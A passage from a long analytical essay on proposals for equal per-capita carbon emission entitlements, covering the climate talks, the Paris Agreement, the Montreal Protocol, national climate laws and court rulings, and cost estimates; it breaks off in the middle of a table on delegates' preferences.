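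This calculation goes wrong when an indicator is already an average per person. Ngwadla and Rajamani note that India emitted 1.4 times as much per person as Swaziland between 1990 and 2010, and 1,437 times as much in total. On the per-person indicator, India's share of the world's effort would therefore be only 1.4 times Swaziland's, although it had roughly a thousand times as many people. Emissions per person can indicate how much to ask of each inhabitant, but they cannot give a country's share of a total until someone multiplies them by population. (The estimate of the total effort has a slip too. It prices 44 billion tonnes at $35 each and arrives at $154 billion a year, when the product is $1,540 billion.)

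Ngwadla and Rajamani offered the figures only as a demonstration, and governments could have fixed the method. But emissions per person were one of nine indicators, and the result was a benchmark for judging pledges that would not have given any country a right to emit.

Ethiopia did propose such a right at talks in Bonn in June 2013, Raman reports in *ADP*. It asked governments to cap the temperature rise and divide the remaining "atmospheric space" into national emission rights, based on population, income and emissions since 1751. A country with a right of zero or less would have used up its share and would have to cut its emissions, while a country with plenty left would receive help to develop without fossil fuels. The proposal was close to the cumulative budgets that Chinese and Indian researchers had worked out a few years earlier. The governments that spoke after Ethiopia mostly discussed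 the milder African framework instead.

### Who opposed it

Gambia, on behalf of the least developed countries, supported the framework in Bonn, as did South Africa and Kenya. The United States thought indicators would start a divisive argument and drive countries away, and said governments were more likely to carry out commitments they had designed themselves. Japan called fairness subjective and doubted that anyone could agree on indicators. Singapore said that choosing them was a political judgement and that the convention already contained the principles governments needed. The EU and Norway were willing to have pledges assessed but did not want a mechanical formula.

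India's opposition is more surprising. It belonged to the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group that had 18 members when it filed *Implementation of all the elements of decision 1/CP.17* (2013). The group included China and Saudi Arabia, but also Egypt, Mali and Sudan, so the African states were not all on one side. Millennium Post quotes the group's objection to any framework that would determine what developing countries should contribute. India argued that "historical responsibility is the only key", and that rich countries should close the gap in ambition themselves.

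The framework would have let India show in numbers that it owed little, since the EU's historical responsibility was five times India's on Ngwadla and Rajamani's indicators. But India had no emission target under the convention's annexes, and the framework would have given it a figure that other governments could have used to ask for more. It had turned down voluntary targets at Kyoto for much the same reason. Saudi Arabia, with high emissions and high income per person, had more to fear from the indicators themselves.

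### From commitments to contributions

The framework came up again in Warsaw in November 2013, but governments spent more of their energy on what to call their pledges. Down To Earth's *Power games at UN climate talks* reports that developed countries wanted every state to make "commitments", while developing countries wanted to promise "actions". China proposed using one word for each group. The United States and the EU opposed a reference to the article of the convention that separates the two groups' duties.

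China had also lost its best per-capita argument. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–23 November 2013* (2013) notes that China's emissions per person had reached the EU's level. Le Roux's *New faultlines widen at UN climate talks* (2013) found that vulnerable countries were growing frustrated with China and India. Natarajan still told the conference that "equity is something more than fairness", according to Third World Network.

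In the last minutes of the final session, negotiators agreed orally on "contributions". The decision invited all countries to prepare "intended nationally determined contributions, without prejudice to the legal nature of the contributions". The word could cover either a commitment, which suggests a duty, or an action, which suggests something a state merely does. *COP 19 Warsaw*, by the American policy group C2ES, calls "nationally determined" the one significant new element of the outcome. Kishan Kumarsingh of Trinidad and Tobago, who co-chaired the talks, writes in a preface to Sharma's *Guide to the Paris Agreement* (2020) that the idea would not have become a reality if he and his co-chair had waited for governments to request a text.

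Ngwadla and Rajamani thought the word "intended" left room for the African proposal, because a government could still revise an intended pledge after others had assessed it. The Lima conference of December 2014 largely ruled this out. Governments could explain why they considered their pledges "fair and ambitious", but nobody would review the pledges individually before Paris, and the UN climate secretariat would only add up their combined effect. The conference also produced a long list of options for the new agreement, which Kumarsingh describes as perhaps its first draft.

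### What the Paris Agreement requires

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it took effect less than a year later. A state's duties under it depend heavily on the verbs:

| Provision | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4.2, first sentence | Each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" pledges "that it intends to achieve" | A duty to have a pledge |
| Article 4.2, second sentence | Parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving" their pledges | A duty to try |
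| Article 4.9 | Each party "shall communicate" a pledge every five years | A duty to renew it |
| Article 4.3 | Each new pledge "will represent a progression" and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition" | A strong expectation, with no formula |
| Article 2.2 | The agreement "will be implemented to reflect equity" | An expectation, with no formula |

A government breaks Article 4.2 if it submits no pledge, or submits one and then does nothing to meet it. A government that pledges to cut emissions by 40 per cent, passes serious laws to do so and manages 30 has missed its pledge but has not broken the article.

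As Wewerinke-Singh and Doebbler point out in *The Paris Agreement*, the treaty has no equivalent of Kyoto's targets or of the branch of Kyoto's compliance system that enforced them. Its committee can help states that fall behind but cannot punish them. Wewerinke-Singh and Doebbler also conclude that the treaty contains only weak legal commitments in the form of reporting obligations, but this understates the duty to pursue domestic measures. The International Court of Justice also held in 2025 that states do not have complete freedom over what they put in their pledges.

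Under Article 4.3, the agreement's main rule on how pledges should change, "progression" is measured against a state's own previous pledge. A country at 15 tonnes per person that promises a 10 per cent cut and later a 20 per cent cut has made progress, though it will still emit 12 tonnes per person. A country at 2 tonnes might make progress by letting its emissions grow more slowly. The article does not require the two to converge. It also calls for each state's "highest possible ambition", which could demand much more of the richer country, but each government decides what is possible. That ambition should also reflect the state's differentiated responsibilities and capabilities "in the light of different national circumstances", a phrase that also ends Article 2.2.

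American lawyers paid especially close attention to the verbs. On the last day, the final draft said that developed countries "shall" lead with economy-wide emission targets. The United States objected, and the secretariat read out a change to "should" in a list of technical corrections. The change allowed Barack Obama to join on his own authority, when "shall" would probably have required the consent of the Senate, which had been so hostile to Kyoto.

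### Why states that disagreed on every formula could sign

When governments divide a fixed total of emissions, any tonne one country gains is lost to the others. Each government then has to fight any principle that would reduce its share, even in a preamble, because someone may later turn the principle into a number. Under the Paris Agreement, one country's pledge does not change what any other country may emit. India could therefore say the agreement embodied historical responsibility, the United States could say it had ended the firewall, and both could sign without resolving the disagreement.

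The wording helped both India and the United States. India got equity and differentiated responsibilities into an operative article four years after Stern had kept them out of the mandate. The United States got the phrase about national circumstances, which it had agreed with China in November 2014 and which allows a country's responsibilities to change as it grows richer. It also got an agreement that does not sort countries' emission duties by the 1992 annexes, although the text still distinguishes developed from developing countries in places. In Durban, Stern had objected to how others would interpret the word "equity", and the qualification left less room for those interpretations.

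The Paris Agreement sets a temperature goal, and every five years governments assess only their collective progress towards it. If their pledges together allow too many emissions to meet the goal, no article determines which countries must cut more.

### How governments call their pledges fair

Three of the pledges submitted before Paris show how differently governments could argue:

| | Main pledge for 2030 | Argument for its fairness |
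|---|---|---|
| India | 33–35% less emissions per unit of economic output than in 2005 | Low emissions per person, about 1.6 tonnes in 2010, and the need to end poverty |
| European Union | Emissions at least 40% below 1990 | Emissions per person down from 12 tonnes in 1990 to 9 in 2012, and to about 6 by 2030 |
| China | Emissions to peak around 2030, with 60–65% less carbon dioxide per unit of output than in 2005 | Its status as a developing country that is still industrialising |

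India and the EU both cited emissions per person, India to compare itself with richer countries and the EU to compare itself with its own past. Both figures are accurate, but the EU's comparison favours countries that started high. At 6 tonnes in 2030, the average European would still emit nearly four times as much as the average Indian did in 2010. China, whose average had caught up with the EU's, cited its stage of development instead.

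India's argument is also limited, because low emissions per person show that a country has used little of the atmosphere but not how much more it may use. India did not revive the common ceiling it had proposed in 1991.

When each state chooses its own standard, their combined emissions can exceed the ceiling. In the earlier two-country example, Arden would choose grandfathering, which allows it 600 million tonnes a year, and Belmar would choose equal shares, which allows it 800 million. Together they would emit 1,400 million tonnes, 40 per cent over their ceiling, though each could defend its share with a recognised principle.

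Yann Robiou du Pont and Malte Meinshausen found something similar in the real pledges in *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges* (2018). They calculated what each country could emit in 2030 under five rules for sharing the effort of staying well below 2 °C. Together, the pledges matched the total emissions that would result if each country followed the rule that was easiest for it. If countries kept choosing this way, the world would warm by about 2.3 °C by 2100. To stay well below 2 °C with each country still using its easiest rule, they would all have to aim for 1.3 °C.

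They also estimated how warm the world would become if other countries took one government's pledge as their benchmark. Warming would reach 2.6 °C with India's pledge as the benchmark, 3.2 °C with the EU's, 4 °C with the American one and over 5.1 °C with China's. India's claim to be doing its share was therefore the best supported of the four, though even its pledge was not enough for the Paris goal. These results make PBL's finding that almost all the pledges for 2035 satisfy at least one rule for staying below 2 °C less reassuring, because countries satisfy different rules, and the emissions those rules allow them add up to more than a safe total.

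### The state of the talks in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's administration gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. That month the White House announced that the country would also leave the 1992 convention. Stern had wanted all the large economies in one legal system, which his own country was now leaving.

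The others kept setting their own targets. For 2035, the EU pledged to cut emissions by 66.25 to 72.5 per cent from 1990 levels, and China pledged to bring its emissions 7 to 10 per cent below their peak, its first target for an absolute cut. China emitted 8.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in 2023, 1.8 times the world average. If the peak is close to that level, a 10 per cent cut would leave about 7.6 tonnes per person.

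At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, developing countries pressed their equity claims mainly over finance and trade. They wanted talks on rich countries' duty to provide climate finance and on measures such as the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports. The conference set up a two-year work programme on finance and a series of dialogues on trade, neither of which concerned how to divide the remaining carbon budget.

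Nitin Desai, an Indian economist who helped run the 1992 Earth Summit for the United Nations, wanted governments to return to that question. *Justice in climate cooperation* (Desai, 2025) proposed replacing the Annex I division with a line at 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person per year. Countries above the line would have the greater immediate responsibility to act. Every country would also plan to keep its average at 3 tonnes until the year it has promised to reach net zero, when it would remove as much carbon dioxide as it emits.

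He got the figure by dividing the carbon budget for 2020 to 2050 by the number of people alive in each year. This gave 3.3 tonnes per person per year for 2 °C and 1.1 tonnes for 1.5 °C. The world emitted 189 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2024, or about 4.7 tonnes per person per year. Subtracting that and ignoring population growth leaves about 3 tonnes a year for 2 °C, so his number is reasonable. For 1.5 °C, less than half a tonne remains. Desai hoped that immediate action could revive the 1.5 °C goal, but on these figures 3 tonnes would far exceed what that goal allows.

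The proposal leaves out past emissions; Desai wanted only a fair division of the remaining carbon budget. In his article for The India Forum, he explains that rich countries are unwilling to accept responsibility for what they have already emitted, although the Annex I countries have 16 per cent of the world's people and produced 63 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions to date.

His use of net-zero dates makes even that division unequal, because each country has chosen its own date:

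| | Net-zero year | Total from 2025 at 3 tonnes a year (tonnes per person) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2050 | 75 |
| China | 2060 | 105 |
| India | 2070 | 135 |

A country gets a larger allowance by promising to finish later, but the budget that Desai divided runs out in 2050. If India's roughly 1.6 billion people emitted 3 tonnes each for another twenty years after that, they would add about 100 billion tonnes. Governments could fix this by counting emissions only up to 2050 for every country, as the German advisory council did in 2009, but India would then lose the extra time.

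Desai suggested starting with a working group under the Paris Agreement, where the United States could not interfere. Governments would still submit their own plans, so 3 tonnes per person would be a standard to aim for, and countries would have no right to sell what they did not use. He hoped that India, at 2.1 tonnes per person, and Brazil, at 2.3, would promote the idea together, since both are below the standard. China is far above it and would join Europe in the group with the greater duty to act, after more than thirty years alongside India outside Annex I.

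## Per-capita figures that did acquire legal force

Desai's line at 3 tonnes per person would determine which countries had to act first, without giving any country an allowance. In 1987, four years before India proposed its ceiling on carbon dioxide, governments agreed to a very similar binding rule in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since then, per-capita figures have also influenced national climate laws and court rulings.

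### The Montreal Protocol's 0.3 kilograms

Article 5 of the original Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person a year and stayed below that level during the delay (UNEP, *Article 5*). A country of 100 million people, for example, could use up to 30,000 tonnes a year. In both figures, each chemical is weighted by how much ozone it destroys.

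After the delay, the country made its cuts from a baseline, which was the lower of 0.3 kilograms per person and its average consumption in 1995–1997. Two countries of 100 million people each that used 0.05 and 0.25 kilograms per person in those years would have baselines of 5,000 and 25,000 tonnes. Population capped the baseline, but below that cap the rule grandfathered each country's own consumption, which gave governments a reason to use more of the chemicals in those three years.

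The article uses the word "entitled" only for the delay and the use of that baseline. A country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could not sell the difference. It also could not keep its allowance, because governments agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely.

Rich countries could easily accept the threshold because the countries below it used few of these chemicals, and letting India wait did not require any rich country to make deeper cuts. The danger was that use in developing countries would grow. They had nearly 4 billion people, and at 0.3 kilograms each they would have used more than 1.1 million tonnes a year, roughly as much as the whole world used in the mid-1980s. The delay was therefore safe only if developing countries joined the treaty and switched to other chemicals before they reached the ceiling.

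A country could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, because manufacturers were developing replacements for most uses. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol committed the parties to help developing countries obtain these replacements and to facilitate subsidies for them. In 1992, a poor country asked to give up coal had no comparable replacement at a similar price.

India and China stayed out at first because they did not think the promise of help was firm enough. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the London meeting created a fund to cover developing countries' additional costs. In the version now in force, UNEP's *Article 5* states that developing countries' compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation". A country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived can report this to the other parties. They may not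 start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do.

Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, starting with a ban on importing the controlled chemicals from them. The text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, exempts a non-member if the parties found it in full compliance and it had submitted its data. A country could therefore keep its export markets without joining only if it made the same cuts as the members. Neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement has a clause restricting trade with non-members.

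*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also let a country with factories still under construction add their output to its 1986 baseline, provided its consumption stayed within 0.5 kilograms per person.

Governments set a similar ceiling of 0.2 kilograms per person for a second group of chemicals in 1990, but they dropped population from the baselines for the chemicals that replaced CFCs. For hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a developing country's baseline is its average consumption in 2009 and 2010. For hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), it is the average for 2020–2022, or 2024–2026 for some countries, plus 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline. Countries that used more in those years may use more during the phase-down, whatever their population.

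### Britain's 80 per cent

In Britain, equal emissions per person helped to determine a statutory target. The government asked its new advisory body, the Climate Change Committee, how far the country should cut its emissions by 2050. In its 2008 answer, the committee started from the world's emissions of all greenhouse gases, which it thought should fall to between 20 and 24 billion tonnes a year by 2050. Divided among a projected 9.2 billion people, this came to between 2.1 and 2.6 tonnes each.

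Britain emitted about 800 million tonnes in 1990. If its population reached about 75 million by 2050, equal shares would allow it between 160 and 195 million tonnes, a cut of 76 to 80 per cent. The committee recommended a cut of at least 80 per cent. It argued that no global deal was likely to let rich countries emit much more per person than the world average by 2050, so Britain should plan for the average. It did not argue that everyone had a right to emit the same amount.

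Parliament put the 80 per cent target into the Climate Change Act 2008. The government's earlier goal of 60 per cent also came from a per-capita calculation, by the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. The act made a British minister responsible for meeting the target, but it contained no population formula, so the target would have stayed the same if Britain's population had doubled. The act also could not give India a right to 2.1 tonnes per person.

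In 2019 Parliament raised the target to a 100 per cent cut, or net zero emissions. Equal shares no longer affect the target, because any share of zero is zero, but they still affect how much each country may emit before reaching it.

### Germany's 6.7 billion tonnes

The budget in the German case *Neubauer* came from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a different body from the WBGU. The council aimed for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75 °C. With rounded figures, its calculation went like this:

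1. *Global budget.* For a two-in-three chance, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that people could emit 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2018 onwards for 1.5 °C, and 1,170 billion for 2 °C. The figure for 1.75 °C was about 800 billion.
2. *Start year.* The council counted from 2016, just after governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Adding about 80 billion tonnes for 2016 and 2017 gives 880 billion.
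3. *Population share.* Germany had 1.1 per cent of the world's people, and 1.1 per cent of 880 billion is about 9.7 billion.
4. *Emissions already used.* Germany emitted about 3 billion tonnes from 2016 to 2019, which left 6.7 billion from 2020.

That is about 81 tonnes for each German. Germany produced just under 2 per cent of the world's emissions, so grandfathering from the same start year would have left it about 14 billion tonnes, twice as much. An earlier start year would have left it much less, and the WBGU had found that Germany's budget counted from 1990 was already slightly below zero.

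The Federal Constitutional Court compared the 6.7 billion tonnes with emissions under Germany's climate law, which aimed to cut them to 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. For carbon dioxide, that meant a cut from about 0.7 billion tonnes a year in 2019 to 0.47 billion. A steady decline would use up about 6.4 billion tonnes by the end of 2030 and leave Germany 0.3 billion for all later years.

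*Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* explains that the court found no breach of the state's duty to protect people from climate change, partly because Germany's fair share of the global budget was uncertain. The court based its ruling on people's future freedom instead. If Germany used up most of its budget by 2030, the government would later have to restrict people's lives severely to stay within the rest. The court therefore ordered lawmakers to set out the cuts after 2030 in more detail. IGSD's memo goes too far in describing the court as holding that the 55 per cent cut was insufficient.

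The court used the population-based budget to find that the law postponed too much of the emissions reduction, but would not use it to set a stricter target for 2030. The article argues that the judges could have gone further by relying on a per-capita calculation. Parliament went further without an order, and within months it raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

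### Switzerland and the word "even"

Courts had used per-capita figures more loosely before *Neubauer*. In *Urgenda*, which the Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2019, the government argued that a recommended cut of 25 to 40 per cent by 2020 applied to the Annex I countries as a group and not necessarily to the Netherlands. According to IGSD, the court replied that the state had not shown why the Netherlands should do less than the group, and noted that Dutch income and emissions per person were among the highest. It upheld an order to cut emissions by 25 per cent, the bottom of the range. The per-capita figures helped defeat the government's argument but did not determine the size of the cut.

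Equal shares came up directly in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women argued that weak climate policy violated its members' right to private and family life, and submitted an estimate of Switzerland's equal share of emissions. The estimate assumed that the world could emit 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Switzerland has about 0.11 per cent of the world's people, so its share was 0.44 billion tonnes, which it would use up by around 2034 under its planned cuts.

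The judges noted that Switzerland was therefore planning to emit more than "even an 'equal per capita emissions' quantification approach would entitle it to use". They found a violation, in part because Switzerland had never quantified a limit on its emissions "through a carbon budget or otherwise". They also rejected Switzerland's argument that its Paris pledge was enough.

According to Bähr (2025), in *KlimaSeniorinnen Judgment*, the association itself considered a simple per-capita split invalid because such a split ignored past emissions and ability to pay. Under the studies it preferred, Switzerland should cut its emissions by 160 to 200 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, partly by paying for cuts abroad. Equal shares were a radical demand when Agarwal and Narain made it in 1991, but by 2024, with the count starting only in 2020, they had become the lenient option for a rich country.

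Bähr, the association's lead counsel, reads the word "even" as a hint that a fair budget must be stricter than equal shares. The judges seemed to regard equal shares as a lenient test that Switzerland had still failed, but they did not make equal shares a legal minimum, and they left governments free to choose their method. Bähr's broader claim, that each state must base its budget on a fair share of the remaining global budget for 1.5 °C, has more support in the judgment, which refers to equity and to differentiated responsibilities. But two governments could follow that principle and arrive at very different budgets.

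Switzerland had argued that there was no agreed method for calculating a fair share, and after losing the case it repeated this argument to the Committee of Ministers, the body of European governments that supervises compliance. Bluwstein (2026) thinks the judgment may be impossible to carry out meaningfully. Switzerland's carbon budget is nearly exhausted on a per-capita basis and already negative on stricter measures of fairness, and respecting a negative budget would require an "emergency brake" that Bluwstein thinks no state can bear.

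### The world court and Bonaire

The International Court of Justice avoided choosing a formula for each state's fair share in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). The opinion was unanimous, as IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* (2025) reports, and the judges would probably have found it much harder to agree on a formula. The opinion's factors for differentiating between states leave out population. Courts can use them to ask more of the Netherlands than of India, but not to calculate either country's allowance. Because the opinion is advisory, it influences other courts but does not directly bind governments.

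A Dutch court soon had to apply this guidance. Greenpeace sued the Netherlands on behalf of the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island of about 26,000 people that has been part of the country since 2010. Greenpeace argued that the Netherlands owed at least an equal per-capita share of the remaining budget for 1.5 °C, and that experts widely agreed on this. Houthoff's *The Hague District Court orders the Dutch State to adopt stricter emission* (2026) puts the budget Greenpeace claimed at 448 million tonnes from January 2024, about 25 tonnes for each of the country's 18 million people.

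On 28 January 2026, The Hague District Court (2026) found that the state had violated the islanders' rights by doing too little about emissions and by protecting them from climate change later and less systematically than people in the European Netherlands. The state had not effectively disputed that its policy allowed much higher emissions per person than the average share of the global budget. The court thought the state needed to explain this, since the climate treaties call for equity and for rich countries to lead. The state gave no explanation, and the court counted that against it.

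The Dutch court thus required a government to give a convincing reason for exceeding an equal per-capita share, but did not treat the excess itself as a breach. The judges added that a rich country can make its extra effort by helping other countries instead of cutting its own emissions faster. They refused to order a national carbon budget or the much steeper cuts that Greenpeace wanted, but they gave the state 18 months to put binding targets for the years up to 2050 into law, and told it to disclose the emission allowance on which it bases its policy.

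The judges criticised grandfathering, but the minimum standard they applied is a form of it. They held that Annex I countries must cut emissions by at least 43 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. If two countries each made only this cut, one would go from 10 tonnes per person to 5.7 and the other from 5 tonnes to 2.85. The court called this a lower limit and expected rich countries to do more, but it did not specify how much more.

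Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt, in Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), point out that the court found the Dutch targets too weak but did not say what would be enough. They also question the court's legal basis for the 43 per cent figure, which comes from non-binding conference decisions. Völkerrechtsblog describes equal per-capita shares as one of the more controversial approaches to equity, so Greenpeace's claim of wide agreement was probably too strong. The ruling may be overturned, because the government is continuing its appeal (The Daily Herald, *Dutch continue appeal in Bonaire climate case*, 2026).

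### Thresholds, benchmarks, targets and entitlements

The cases fall into three of four possible categories:

| Category | Case | What the per-capita figure does | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Decides which developing countries may delay their cuts, and caps their use meanwhile | Not adopted |
| Domestic target | UK Climate Change Act, 2008 | Supplies the reasoning for an 80 per cent cut | Used by the advisers, absent from the act |
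| Benchmark | *Urgenda*, 2019 | Helps to rebut the claim that the Netherlands could do less than other rich countries | Not adopted |
| Benchmark | *Neubauer*, 2021 | Shows how little Germany would have left after 2030 | Used to test the law, not required |
| Benchmark | *KlimaSeniorinnen*, 2024 | Shows that Swiss plans failed a lenient test | Mentioned, not adopted |
| Benchmark | Bonaire, 2026 | Requires the state to justify emissions above the average share | Used to test policy, not required |
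| Transferable entitlement | None | | |

The International Court of Justice is not in the table because it used no per-capita figure to measure any country's share.

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to filling the last row. A later clause, reproduced by PacLII, an online library of Pacific law, lets one industrialised country transfer part of its HCFC allowance to another, but only if its own CFC consumption in 1989 was no more than 0.25 kilograms per person. The rule is binding, includes a per-capita figure and applies to a right that a state can transfer. But population only helps to decide which countries may transfer. The size of the allowance depends on what the country consumed in 1989, so of two qualifying countries with equal populations, the one that consumed more that year has more to transfer.

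## Why the proposals failed: the explanations compared

In more than thirty years, governments have not created a transferable per-capita entitlement. People who followed the climate talks blame the cost to rich countries, the consensus rule, China's growth, disagreement about fairness, developing countries' own tactics, or the decision to bargain over tonnes of emissions at all. Most of these explanations sound plausible after the fact. To tell them apart, we have to ask what we would have expected to see if each were true, and whether it happened.

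### What equal shares would have cost

If the proposals failed because of their cost, we would expect the countries facing the largest permit bills to have resisted hardest, and governments to have accepted per-capita rules that cost them little.

Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, estimated what several rules would cost in 2020. They assumed that countries would trade permits freely and bring carbon dioxide emissions 15 per cent below the expected level, at a price of $80 per tonne of carbon, or about $22 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The costs are percentages of each group's income, and a minus sign means a gain:

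| Rule | United States | European Union | Russia | G-77 and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.75 | −0.42 |
| Grandfathering | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Costs shared by current emissions | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Costs shared by emissions since 1860 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Costs shared by income | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The permit sales behind the first row follow from their figures for population and emissions. The United States would have had an allowance of about 373 million tonnes of carbon and emitted 1,765 million, so it would have bought permits worth $111 billion a year. The European Union would have paid $48 billion and Russia $23 billion. The G-77 and China would have sold $227 billion worth. (These are dollars of the year 2000.)

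Equal shares would have cost the United States nearly ten times as much as grandfathering. Even a rule that counted emissions since 1860 would have cost it far less than equal shares, because that rule would have divided only the cost of reducing emissions.

The target was also modest, since the world would still have emitted a quarter more after the cut than in 2002. *SkyShares* (Barder, Evans and Lépissier, 2015) modelled a 2 °C limit with convergence by 2030. The United States would have paid 0.73 per cent of its income in 2025, and high-income countries together 1.45 per cent in 2030 and almost 3 per cent in 2050. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries would have received about $416 billion in 2025, three times what all donors gave in aid in 2013.

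*From Global Policies to Phase Out Fossil Fuels To a Sustainable Union* (Fabre, 2025) puts the transfers from North to South at over $600 billion in 2035, rising to more than $1 trillion a year between 2040 and 2065. At COP29 in 2024, rich countries agreed to mobilise $300 billion a year by 2035, including loans. When they met their earlier goal of $100 billion a year, only $26 billion of the money was in grants.

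Per-capita entitlements would have cost the United States 0.7 per cent of its income. It could have afforded that, but its negotiators were choosing between treaties, and other rules would have achieved the same emissions cut at a tenth of the cost.

Cost mostly explains the pattern of opposition. Saudi Arabia and the United States, which had very high emissions per person, were among the firmest opponents, while France, which had low emissions for a rich country, itself proposed convergence. Rich states also accepted the Montreal Protocol's per-capita threshold, which cost them little. Angela Merkel's support in 2007 fits less well, though she never named a date by which Germany would have had to pay. It is harder to explain by cost why countries that stood to gain hundreds of billions of dollars pressed the claim so weakly.

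### Who could block the rule

Perhaps supporters pressed for per-capita entitlements, but the consensus rule let a few states block them. If so, one would expect a large majority in favour, a handful of objectors, and better results wherever consensus was not required.

On paper, per-capita entitlements could have a majority. According to The India Forum, 100 developing countries, about half of the climate convention's parties, emitted less than 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in 2023. Fabre blames the consensus rule for agreements that go no further than the least willing countries will accept.

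The record only partly supports the explanation that rich countries vetoed the proposals. At Kyoto, American objections kept India's wording on entitlements out of the protocol. But in 1991, India dropped the common ceiling before any rich country needed to veto it, after failing to win over the other developing countries, including Saudi Arabia. Developing countries have also never used their numbers to vote a per-capita article into the convention, although they could.

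They had a good reason not to try. If the 100 low emitters had adopted equal shares among themselves and invited everyone else to join, nearly all of them would have had permits to sell, and nobody would have needed to buy any. A per-capita treaty needs the countries that would pay, and they can refuse to ratify it under any voting rule. The veto therefore matters mainly because of the cost to large emitters, who would have had little reason to block a rule that left each of them slightly better off.

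Fabre proposes that willing countries form a union and trade emissions permits among themselves, without waiting for the holdouts. He estimates that if oil exporters with a quarter of current emissions stayed outside, the world would be about 0.3 °C warmer in 2100 than if everyone took part. To attract members, he would give every middle-income country at least the carbon budget it would use under its present plans. For China that would probably be more than an equal per-capita share, so even a union designed to avoid a veto would have to depart from equal shares to gain its largest member.

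### How China's interest changed

China was once an obvious member of any per-capita coalition, because in 1995 it emitted 2.9 tonnes per person, or 0.7 times the world average. Its per-person emissions passed the average in the mid-2000s. If losing China made the proposals fail, they should have done well before then and badly afterwards.

The table compares the four largest emitters. The figures for China's and India's emissions per person come from The India Forum, and the others are rounded:

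| | Carbon dioxide per person, 2023 (tonnes) | Compared with world average | Share of all past fossil emissions | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 3 times | 24% | 4% |
| European Union | 5.5 | 1.2 times | 17% | 5.5% |
| China | 8.4 | 1.8 times | 15% | 17.5% |
| India | 2.1 | 0.45 times | 3.5% | 18% |

Under a rule that counts only current emissions, China is now a buyer. *SkyShares* put China's net cost in 2025 at 1.37 per cent of income, nearly twice the American figure, while India would have gained 2.63 per cent. *A global incentive scheme to reduce carbon emissions* describes a simpler plan, in which countries above the world average pay for each excess tonne and countries below it receive money. At $10 a tonne, the United States and China would together pay more than $70 billion a year. On the 2023 figures, China would pay about $50 billion and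 the United States $30 billion, and India would be among the main recipients.

Counting past emissions used to solve this problem for China, but it no longer helps much. Humanity has emitted roughly 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. China's share of that total is only 2.5 percentage points below its share of population, so counting all past emissions would add about 45 billion tonnes to its budget, less than four years of its present emissions. It would add about 260 billion tonnes to India's budget, or 85 years of India's present emissions.

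China's behaviour follows these numbers fairly closely. It backed convergence in 1991 and India's amendment in 1997, but had turned sceptical by 2007. However, governments had turned down per-capita rules in 1992 and 1997, when China would have been one of the biggest sellers. Its change of interest made a later agreement harder, but cannot explain those early failures.

The European Union's emissions per person have moved the other way and are now only slightly above the world average. Barder and colleagues expected equal shares to cost it just 0.3 per cent of its income in 2025. The EU still has not proposed a binding per-capita rule, although it should have become keener on equal shares if cost were all that mattered. Part of the reason may be that a rapidly falling global total would soon make even average emitters buy permits.

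### Whether negotiators choose the cheapest rule

A government that disliked equal per-capita shares could instead defend grandfathering, capacity or historical responsibility as fair. If rivalry between these principles caused the proposals to fail, governments should have favoured whichever rule suited them, and no rule should have attracted enough support to win.

Lange and colleagues tested the first part. In 2004 they emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy to ask how strongly they expected each of four major parties to support each rule, and received 230 responses. Sixty per cent of respondents expected strong support for equal shares from the G-77 and China, compared with 40 per cent for the EU, 36 per cent for the United States and 31 per cent for Russia. Respondents expected less support from the EU, Russia and the United States for rules that would cost those parties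 more. The researchers found no clear link for the G-77 and China.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the survey measured what people thought the parties wanted, and someone who believes that governments are selfish will report selfish positions. The differences in cost also come almost entirely from one rule, equal shares. Under the other rules that respondents assessed, the EU's costs range only from 0.04 to 0.06 per cent of income. Sharing costs by income was the cheapest rule for the United States, yet it was the one that the fewest respondents expected the country to support. The result mainly confirms that people expected rich countries to dislike equal shares.

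Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2020), in *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*, asked delegates for their own preferences. They contacted 5,840 people from the Cancún and Durban conferences and analysed answers from 329, who came from 112 countries. Each delegate divided 100 points among seven rules for sharing out emission cuts, or added another. Equal shares received these average weights:

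| Delegates' home countries | Weight for equal shares |
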